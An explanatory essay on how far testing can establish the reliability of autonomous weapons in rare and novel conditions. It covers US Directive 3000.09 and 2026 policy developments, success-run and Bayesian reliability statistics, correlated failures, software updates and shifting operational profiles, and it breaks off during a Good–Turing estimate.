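# What testing can and cannot show about autonomous weapons in rare and novel conditions

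## Reliability claims and the testing that weapons must pass

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, gives an early example and a recent one. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy an enemy radar on its own. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that reportedly finds and attacks targets even where jamming has cut the radio link to its crew. Before a military fields such a weapon, someone has to judge how reliable it is, and tests supply much of the evidence. How much those tests can show about rare or unforeseen conditions is as much a statistical question as a military one.

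Suppose a crew launches a drone with a camera and a warhead towards a patch of countryside where the enemy is believed to keep mobile rocket launchers. Jamming blocks the radio link and satellite navigation, so the crew cannot steer the drone or call it back. The drone flies a search pattern while its software scores every vehicle in view on how closely it resembles a launcher. It dives on the first vehicle whose score passes a threshold.

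### What counts as a failure

The drone may miss a target by flying over a launcher without attacking it. It may attack the wrong target, such as a farm truck, a friendly vehicle or an inflatable decoy. Or the crew may lose the drone because it crashes, runs out of power or drifts off course without satellite signals.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If engineers raise the threshold score, the drone will attack fewer trucks but pass over more launchers. A high enough threshold would prevent every attack on a truck, but only by preventing all attacks. A reliability figure for this drone therefore means little without a statement of which events count as failures. Whoever calculates the figure must also decide how to count an attack on the decoy, which harms no civilian but wastes the weapon.

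The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines failure broadly as any loss of intended function, whether the cause is a coding error, an operator's mistake, jamming, a decoy or an unanticipated situation. The directive gives special weight to the "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. That term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so a weapon can fail even when it hits its intended target. Under the directive's glossary, a weapon that avoids all risk by never engaging does not meet the standard either.

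### The four parts of a reliability claim

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure in one trial, hour or mile under stated conditions. A reliability claim that other people can check includes a definition of failure, a rate, a confidence level and a set of conditions. For the drone, the claim might be that on a daytime summer flight over open farmland, against jammers like those on the test range, the chance that it attacks anything other than a launcher is at most 1 in 100, at 95% confidence.

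The rate needs a unit, and the choice matters because a rate per flight depends on how many vehicles the drone passes. If the drone passes 20 harmless vehicles on a typical test flight, and each carries the same independent risk, a wrong-target rate of 1 in 100 flights corresponds to roughly 1 in 2,000 vehicles. Over a busier district, with 200 harmless vehicles in view, the same drone would attack a wrong target on nearly 1 flight in 10. The rate per flight rises because the operational profile has changed, which is the mix of conditions met in real use and the frequency of each.

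The confidence level describes the statistical procedure behind the claim. Testers cannot learn the true failure rate from any finite number of flights, so they calculate an upper bound from the flights they have. If they repeated the whole test many times, a procedure with a 95% confidence level would give a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The 95% is not the chance that the next flight succeeds. The same confidence level can accompany a very high failure rate or a very low one, though claiming a lower rate takes more flights.

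Engineers usually write down the conditions in which a system is meant to be used, called its operating envelope. For the drone, the envelope might specify daylight, wind below a certain speed, open ground and known types of jammer. Test results from inside the envelope give no statistical bound for a flight outside it.

### Rare and novel conditions

A rare condition is one that people could describe in advance but that seldom occurs. For a drone designed for a dry region, a launcher under a snow-covered camouflage net would be rare. A test team that thinks of this case can find a net, wait for snow and fly the drone over the covered launcher twenty times. Weather records will give some idea of how often crews should expect it.

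A novel condition is one that nobody listed when the engineers designed and tested the system. Suppose that, a year after the drone enters service, a relief agency brings in crane trucks to clear rubble, and a folded crane has almost the same outline as a launch rail in the camera image. Nobody listed cranes, so nobody tested the drone with them, and the test record gives no failure rate for a district full of them. If one engineer had thought of cranes, the trucks would have been a rare condition with its own trial, so novelty depends on what the designers and testers wrote down as well as on the world.

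An enemy, unlike the weather, can deliberately create conditions in which a weapon fails. An enemy who discovers that a certain arrangement of tarpaulins defeats the drone has every reason to use it on all their launchers. A condition that was rare in testing, or absent from it, can then become the usual one.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. They look for faults and check the system against its specification by running the drone's software on stored images, measuring its navigation error under a jammer of known power, and flying it over a range where instruments record every movement. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions, and evaluators judge whether it is fit for combat. A crew with ordinary training launches the drone against an opposing force that hides,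 jams and sets out decoys. A system can do well in developmental testing and still do badly in operational testing, since a tired crew may enter the wrong search area into a drone that works perfectly. Policy documents usually also use the phrase "verification and validation". Verification checks that a product matches its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

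Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* recounts. The version of 25 January 2023 replaced it. It requires the Department of Defense to put autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, this work must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods in response to it. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for input. The jammed drone cannot ask, so it would have to break off. A weapon must also be robust enough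 to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The imaginary drone would also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Several classes of weapon are exempt from these reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks. A substantial change in algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures can trigger a new review. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause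 does not cover the general duty to test.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate, minimum number of trials or statistical confidence level; "sufficient confidence" is a judgement that officials make. It leaves such figures to be set elsewhere, requiring the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A general policy can reasonably avoid a single figure for all weapons. The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea need not be as reliable as a drone that searches farmland with villages in it. But this is a reason to set different numbers for different weapons rather than none at all. Without a number, two review boards could look at the same fifty clean flights, reach opposite decisions and both claim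 to have followed the directive.

Before senior officials approve a weapon for use, the directive requires them to verify that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations, and that a monitoring regime is in place. These requirements evidently allow for faults that testing misses. But each correction produces a weapon somewhat different from the one tested, so the directive calls for further testing to show that changes have not degraded critical safety features.

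The military may not always do what its policies require. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the auditors assessed them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than Directive 3000.09. The uncertainty about monitoring still matters because monitoring is the main safeguard against conditions that testers never listed.

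### The directive since June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it annually thereafter. The order was meant to speed up military use of AI, but *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists "assurance" among the memorandum's four pillars, with the aim of making AI systems reliable, robust and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put US and allied personnel at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would mitigate the risks of any revision that compressed testing.

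The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the directive of January 2023 is probably still in force, though the Pentagon does not publish every policy change immediately.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, though the administration proposes to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its provisions were still proposals when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*,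 and work was under way on a version that both chambers could pass.

### Why the question presses now

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without public disclosure, a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces determine what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter is thus a forecast and authorises no particular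 weapon. By then Anthropic, an AI company whose tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, had already fallen out with the department after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

International rules are unlikely to set the missing standard soon. In September 2026, US and Russian delegations at United Nations negotiations succeeded in removing draft requirements that autonomous weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

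On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command is still a proposal. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and writes that the command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* disagrees, saying that the president could create the command under existing law and that only its special budget and acquisition powers might need legislation.

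In a letter of 19 October, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. They promised not to declare systems ready on paper. Using combat performance as evidence makes sense because combat exposes a weapon to enemies and surroundings that no test range reproduces, but it also means that some of the evidence about reliability would arrive only after the weapon was in use.

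Rare failures matter more when more systems are in use. Hegseth wants to go from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Many of those machines will carry no weapon or will have a human pilot. But suppose that a drone like the imaginary one attacks a wrong target on 1 flight in 1,000. A test of 100 flights would show no such attack about nine times in ten, yet 100,000 flights in war would result in about 100 of them.

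## How many failure-free trials a reliability claim needs

If test flights are independent, the chance that all of them go well is the product of the chances for each one. A drone that attacks a wrong target on 1 flight in 1,000 therefore has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of completing 100 test flights without a failure. Testers can use the same calculation to find how many failure-free flights they need to support a given reliability claim.

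### The success-run formula

Let R be the drone's reliability per flight and n the number of test flights. The chance that all n flights go well is R^n. Suppose the testers want to claim a reliability of at least 99%. Of all the drones that do not deserve the claim, the hardest to catch is one that falls just short of 99%, and its chance of n clean flights is almost exactly 0.99^n. For 299 flights that comes to just under 5%. If the testers agree beforehand to make the claim only after 299 clean flights, an undeserving drone will get it at most 5 times in 100. The confidence level is what remains:

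C = 1 − R^n

To find n, move the terms round and take natural logarithms:

R^n = 1 − C

n × ln R = ln(1 − C)

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

The answer is then rounded up to the next whole number. According to Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, most engineers use 95% or 99% confidence, though the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Clean trials at 50% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
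|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more trials. Supporting a claim of a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many, so the number of trials depends mainly on the failure rate claimed.

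The 95% column follows the rule of three. The number of clean trials needed is about 3/p when the failure rate p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then about −p and ln 0.05 is about −3. Conversely, n clean trials support a failure rate of at most about 3/n.

Suppose the crew flies the drone twenty times over the launcher under its snow-covered net, and the drone succeeds every time. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 14% on its failure rate. A drone that failed on one such flight in seven would still pass this test about one time in twenty. Fifty clean flights lower the bound to 5.8%, and a hundred lower it to just under 3%. Because these are upper bounds, the drone's true failure rate may be close to zero, but twenty clean flights cannot distinguish that from a failure rate of one in seven.

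To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, testers need 299 flights with no failures, or 473 flights if they allow one failure. They must choose between these rules before they start. Suppose they plan 299 flights, have one failure along the way, and then decide to continue to 473. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 can now pass with no failures in 299 flights or one in 473, and it will do so about 7.6% of the time. The procedure therefore gives about 92% confidence instead of 95%.

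The test can also reject good weapons. A drone that fails on 1 flight in 200 has half the failure rate the claim allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. At 1 failure in 1,000 flights, the chance rises to 74%. A manufacturer who wants a comfortable chance of passing must either build a drone with at most a tenth of the allowed failure rate or pay for a longer test that tolerates some failures. These figures support a commander's complaint that such testing keeps useful weapons out of service.

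### One failure in a billion

Reliability requirements for airliners and other machines that carry people show how quickly the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement of the time, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. They then calculated how long a test would last, on average, before it produced one failure.

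| Copies running at once | Average hours until one failure | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 114,155 |
| 100 | 100 million | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 114 |

Even these times are too short for a sound conclusion, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli added that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

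They found one exception, a system that makes decisions seldom and that engineers can test much faster than it runs in real life. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the full test lasts 1.32 years on average. At ten inputs a second, the usual pace of flight control, it again takes more than a million years. The imaginary drone's software scores every vehicle in a moving camera image, so its pace is much closer to that of flight control.

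Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by another route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a failure-free run allows anyone to expect of the future. Imagine an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates have become implausible: the weight on a rate λ has shrunk in proportion to e^(−λt). If the observer averages over the rates that remain, the chance of another s hours without failure is

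t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a roughly even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For a 95% chance, the further failure-free period can be only one nineteenth as long as the test, or about 53 hours.

After those 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer would still give a drone a 99.9% chance of completing a one-hour flight. But a military that buys drones by the thousand will fly 1,000 hours in an afternoon, with about a 50% chance of at least one failure.

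### The RAND study's three questions

In the best-known use of these calculations, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the American road death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

"Driving to Safety" starts with a fleet of autonomous cars that never kills anyone. By the success-run formula, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to demonstrate a reliability of at least 99.9999989% per mile with 95% confidence. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

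Real fleets will have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock next asked how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. A count of x deaths varies by chance by about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 400 years.

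The remaining question was how many miles would show that driverless cars are better than people. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. If h is the human rate and λ the rate for driverless cars, the formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of falsely claiming superiority at 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, known as the test's power. The test then requires 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Without the 0.842, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would miss a real improvement half the time.

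The distances differ so much because the tests have different requirements. Driving 275 million miles establishes only an upper limit on the death rate, and only if there are no deaths. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death, so it would usually fail the test. The 11-billion-mile test allows for deaths and compares the fleet's total with that of human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance. Smaller improvements take much more driving to detect, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

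Less serious events are much more common, so the required test distances are shorter. Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation using rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no events at all, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
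| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. Fleets have since driven far more than the 1.3 million miles that Google's cars had logged by 2015, so the same calculations can now support stronger claims about driverless cars. If anything, the 2016 figures make test driving look more informative than it is. They treat the rate for human drivers as fixed and known, but people fail to report many crashes, and the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

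The same distinctions apply to the drone. Showing that it attacks a wrong target on at most 1 flight in 100 takes 299 flights without such an attack. Measuring a rate of about 1 in 100 to within 20% takes about 9,600 flights. Proving that the drone does better than the soldiers it replaces also takes many flights, unless the improvement is large. Advocates of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that this is the only standard a machine need meet. If a human crew attacks a wrong target on 1 mission in 100 and the drone on 1 in 125, demonstrating the improvement takes about 12,400 test flights by the formula, and more if nobody knows the crew's rate precisely.

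### Using what engineers already know

All these calculations use only the test results. Engineers usually know something about the system before testing, from design reviews, simulations and experience with similar products, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. This changes the meaning of a statement of 95% confidence, which now says that the assessor assigns a 95% probability to the failure rate being below the limit.

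The weak point is the prior, meaning what the assessor believed before the test, because the conclusion depends heavily on it when a test produces few or no failures. Few people can honestly express their prior as a complete probability distribution. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of this distribution and assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to the RAND example. Their assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that the cars have met an engineering goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. With no deaths in the test, that prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate.

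With only two possibilities left, we can do the calculation in odds. The prior odds that the cars are good are 9 to 1. A 95% belief that they are good corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Each clean mile raises the odds slightly, because a good car is slightly more likely than a bad one to complete it. It takes 69 million clean miles to reach 19 to 1, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation.

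The saving comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who starts at 10% instead of 90% needs 476 million clean miles, more than in the RAND calculation, and one who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost the RAND figure. For the assessor who starts at 90%, the road test adds rather little, raising that belief only to 95%. No number of clean miles can justify claiming a rate below the original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about such rates.

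Conservative Bayesian inference also requires far more miles than the RAND approach once deaths have occurred. To support a claim of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles after 43 deaths, the RAND approach requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even for an assessor who started out 90% sure.

The result therefore depends on whether an assessor can defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety mechanism, separate from the learned software and open to conventional checking, could justify a strong prior. On the drone, this might be a few lines of ordinary code that disarm the warhead outside the search area. Engineers could check that code thoroughly and have good reason to believe that the drone will not attack a village ten kilometres away. But the code would not help the camera software tell a farm truck from a launcher inside the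 area, so it could not justify a strong prior about that failure. Zhao and colleagues call finding sufficiently strong priors for driverless cars an unsolved problem.

### Modest targets

A ten-billion-hour test is unnecessary if nobody needs the reliability it would establish. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, contrasts the aircraft requirement of one failure in a billion flight hours with that for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which could fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The lower requirement was acceptable because a reactor seldom needs an emergency shutdown. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes 2,995 demands without a failure, and engineers did extensive statistical testing of the software after the plant received its licence.

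Ashmore (2014), of the UK defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues for modest reliability figures in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He starts with the harm of having no figure. Suppose a system fails if a mechanical part breaks, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails 1 time in 100. Safety analysts who have no figure for the software often enter an absurdly small one, such as 10^−31. The software and its backup then appear never to fail together, so the analysts work on the mechanical part. If the software really fails 1 time in 100, the pair fails together 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often as that part. Even a software figure that was right only to within a factor of ten would have shown the analysts that the software and its backup needed attention.

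Ashmore argues that such figures are achievable for software that computers can test automatically. Claiming at most one failure in a million with 99% confidence requires 4.61 million tests without a failure. His team's test bench, which checked each answer against a formal specification, ran 320 cases a second on one processor core, so it would need about four hours. For some small programs, a team can test every possible input and doesn't need statistics. Ashmore estimated that a 32-core machine could do this within a day for a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off switches, which have about 134 million possible combinations.

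Ashmore's method works only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as those in service, the test hardware behaves like the real hardware, and an automatic check can detect wrong answers. It will not catch errors in the requirements. For software that runs continuously, 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore thinks is barely plausible.

The drone's makers could test the logic that arms the warhead millions of times overnight, but they could not test the drone's camera software on every possible image. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels can take 256^10,000 different forms. Running the software on a few million stored images is easy, but the result applies to the battlefield only if the images resemble what the drone will see there, with each kind of scene in the same proportion.

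Modest reliability targets are still reasonable for many weapons, since no army needs its munitions to be as dependable as an airliner's flight controls. If a commander can tolerate a drone that finds nothing or crashes on 1 flight in 10, 29 clean flights are enough to show with 95% confidence that the drone meets that standard. Attacks on the wrong target are harder to excuse, and the more flights a war involves, the lower the acceptable rate of such attacks. Suppose a government wants to expect no more than one in a war of 100,000 flights. The acceptable rate is then 1 in 100,000, and by the rule of three the test must run to 300,000 clean flights. With the same limit of one expected attack, demonstrating reliability directly takes three times as many flights as the war itself, however long the war.

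### When trials are not independent

The success-run formula multiplies R by itself, which is valid only if the outcomes of the flights are independent. Copies of the same software can easily break this condition. A thousand drones that meet the same jammer on the same afternoon will probably all cope with it or all fail. When many copies fail at once from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

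Suppose 1 in 20 enemy jammers defeats the drone every time and the rest never do. A test team obtains ten jammers at random and flies 100 missions against each. There is a 60% chance that all ten are harmless, which would give the team 1,000 clean flights. By the rule of three, it would then claim a failure rate of at most 0.3%, when the true average is 5%. The team has really carried out only ten trials, one for each jammer, and ten clean trials support a bound of only 26%, however many times the team flies against the same jammers.

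Shared causes also change what a given failure rate means in battle. If drones failed independently at a rate of 5%, a commander would lose about 50 of every thousand launched each day. With the jammers, the commander would lose none on most days and every drone on about one day in twenty. Spare drones can make up for steady losses, but they are useless on a day when jamming disables every drone, because they will fail for the same reason.

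Failures can cluster even when only one machine is flying. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons. A system may enter difficult conditions and stay in them for a while, one error may corrupt the program's internal state and make further errors more likely, or conditions may grow steadily harsher. The paper's model uses the overall chance of a failure and the chance of a failure immediately after another failure. Trials are independent if the two are equal, but if the second is higher, failures come in bursts separated by long stretches without failures.

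When failures cluster, the long failure-free stretches between them can mislead testers. Under this model, a drone that fails on 1 flight in 100 overall, but on half of the flights that follow a failure, has a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without failing. If the flights were independent, that chance would be 5%. A run of 299 clean flights therefore gives only 78% confidence, rather than 95%, that the drone fails on fewer than 1 flight in 100. Testers would need 591 clean flights to reach 95%.

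Salako and Zhao also found that a long run of successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. They considered an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, wants to claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000, and has some doubt that the trials are independent. As failure-free trials accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the claim first rises and then begins to fall, because the trials may be succeeding for a bad reason. The test cases might all be easy, for example, or the equipment that checks the answers might miss errors. An occasional failure can then be reassuring, since it shows that the test can produce and detect one.

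This result is a worst case rather than a forecast, because the method uses the least favourable belief compatible with what the assessor has stated. The effect disappears if the assessor has grounds to think that the software may contain no faults at all, as with a very simple reactor shutdown system, but few engineers would claim perfection for software that recognises vehicles from the air. Even with such grounds, an assessor who starts 70% sure that the software is perfect, with a 10% suspicion that results are linked, can never become more than about 87.5% confident.

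One remedy for shared faults is to give the drone two or three different programs and have them vote. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, independently, at least two will fail on the same run about 3 times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one run a second, this gives a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million per hour. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

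Voting may still make a drone safer, but testers cannot multiply the separate failure rates and present the product as a measured result. To check that two programs almost never fail together, testers would have to watch for joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as the whole system would. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an analyst who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

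### When the software changes

The formula also assumes that R stays the same from the first trial to the last. But developers test weapons partly to find and fix faults, and each fix can change R. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends that assessors treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free running since then, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage. Trials run before a fix provide no evidence about faults the fix introduced.

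This seems wasteful when a long series of fixes has steadily improved a system, and statisticians have developed models that extend such a trend into the future. The models work fairly well for ordinary software, but a demanding target brings diminishing returns because testing tends to reveal common faults first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood describes, the average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after the 40th failure and 1,054 seconds after the 130th. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold by then, but the program was less than four times as reliable. He also cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

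Zhao and colleagues fitted eight of these models to records of human drivers taking over from Waymo's cars. They found the models useful for planning tests but rejected them as evidence of safety. The forecast that matters is the one for the software after its latest change, and even a model that has been accurate so far cannot reflect a harmful change until the next failure occurs.

Discarding all the old evidence is the most cautious option. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much of it an assessor could keep if the company updated the software in the cars whose reliability claim rested on 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and no more are needed. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version must cover another 19 million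 miles without a death. At 80%, it must cover about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because the strong belief that supported the original claim no longer applies directly to the new version. The same figures apply if the software stays the same and the cars move to a new city.

An army at war may need to update its drones every few weeks as the enemy changes jammers and decoys, and Directive 3000.09 requires that makers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. Suppose the drone's developers issue an update each month and fly 100 test flights without a failure on every version. Under Littlewood's rule, they can never claim a failure rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. To carry evidence over from one version to the next, they would need separate grounds for believing that the update had made nothing worse. That is easier to show for a corrected line in the navigation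 code than for camera software retrained on new images, because retraining meant to improve the recognition of decoys may also alter how the drone scores a farm truck.

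## Why novel conditions escape a test sample

A test record can go out of date even if nobody updates the drone, because its operating conditions change. The success-run formula bounds the average failure rate over the operational profile of the test, and that average changes when the profile does.

### A bound holds for one operational profile

Suppose that flights fall into different kinds of condition. Kind i makes up a share qᵢ of all flights, and the drone fails on a fraction fᵢ of them. The overall failure rate is

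p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + q₃f₃ + …

On ordinary flights over farmland, the imaginary drone fails 1 time in 1,000. On 1 flight in 100 it meets a launcher under an awkward arrangement of tarpaulins, and there it fails 1 time in 5. The overall rate is about 0.3%, so a claim of at most 1 failure in 100 flights is true. The enemy then notices which launchers survive and covers enough others in the same way to affect 60% of flights. The failure rate rises fortyfold, to 12%, although nobody has altered the drone and the testers made no mistake.

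More testing would have helped while the tarpaulins were only rare. A team that flies 20 missions drawn at random from the original profile has an 18% chance of encountering one. The chance rises to 95% with 299 missions, and 3,000 missions would include about 30 with tarpaulins, which is almost certainly enough to reveal a failure rate of 1 in 5.

No single term in the formula can be larger than the total, so fᵢ is at most p/qᵢ. Suppose 299 flights without a failure have shown that p is at most 1%. In a condition that made up a tenth of those flights, the drone then fails at most 1 time in 10. In a condition that made up a hundredth of them, it could fail every time. A novel condition was absent from the test flights, so its share is zero and the test sets no limit on the failure rate there, however many missions the team flew.

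An enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails most often and creates more of them, so the weapon's failure rate in combat moves away from the average and towards the worst case. How often such a condition appeared in testing is therefore a poor guide to how often it will appear in war.

Some of the old evidence still counts if an assessor has good reason to think that the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car whose software stays the same while winter turns to summer. For each season, the assessor starts out 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 traffic scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim at most 1 in 1,000 for the summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car is no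 more likely to fail in summer. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference gives 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. By this method, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and each further batch of winter driving adds less.

In that example, conditions change from harder to easier. The old evidence counts only because the assessor has reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. A drone facing an enemy who adapts will usually move from easier conditions to harder ones. When it does, its assessor has no grounds for that belief and cannot rely on the old evidence.

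### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate how much of a profile a test has missed, provided that the profile stays the same. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method during their wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. Suppose a test team flies 200 missions drawn at random from the profile and sorts them by kind of condition, such as a launcher among trees at dusk or one beside a barn in rain. Many kinds appear several times, and 30 appear exactly once. If N₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n the number of trials, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial brings a new kind is

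N₁ / n = 30 / 200 = 15%

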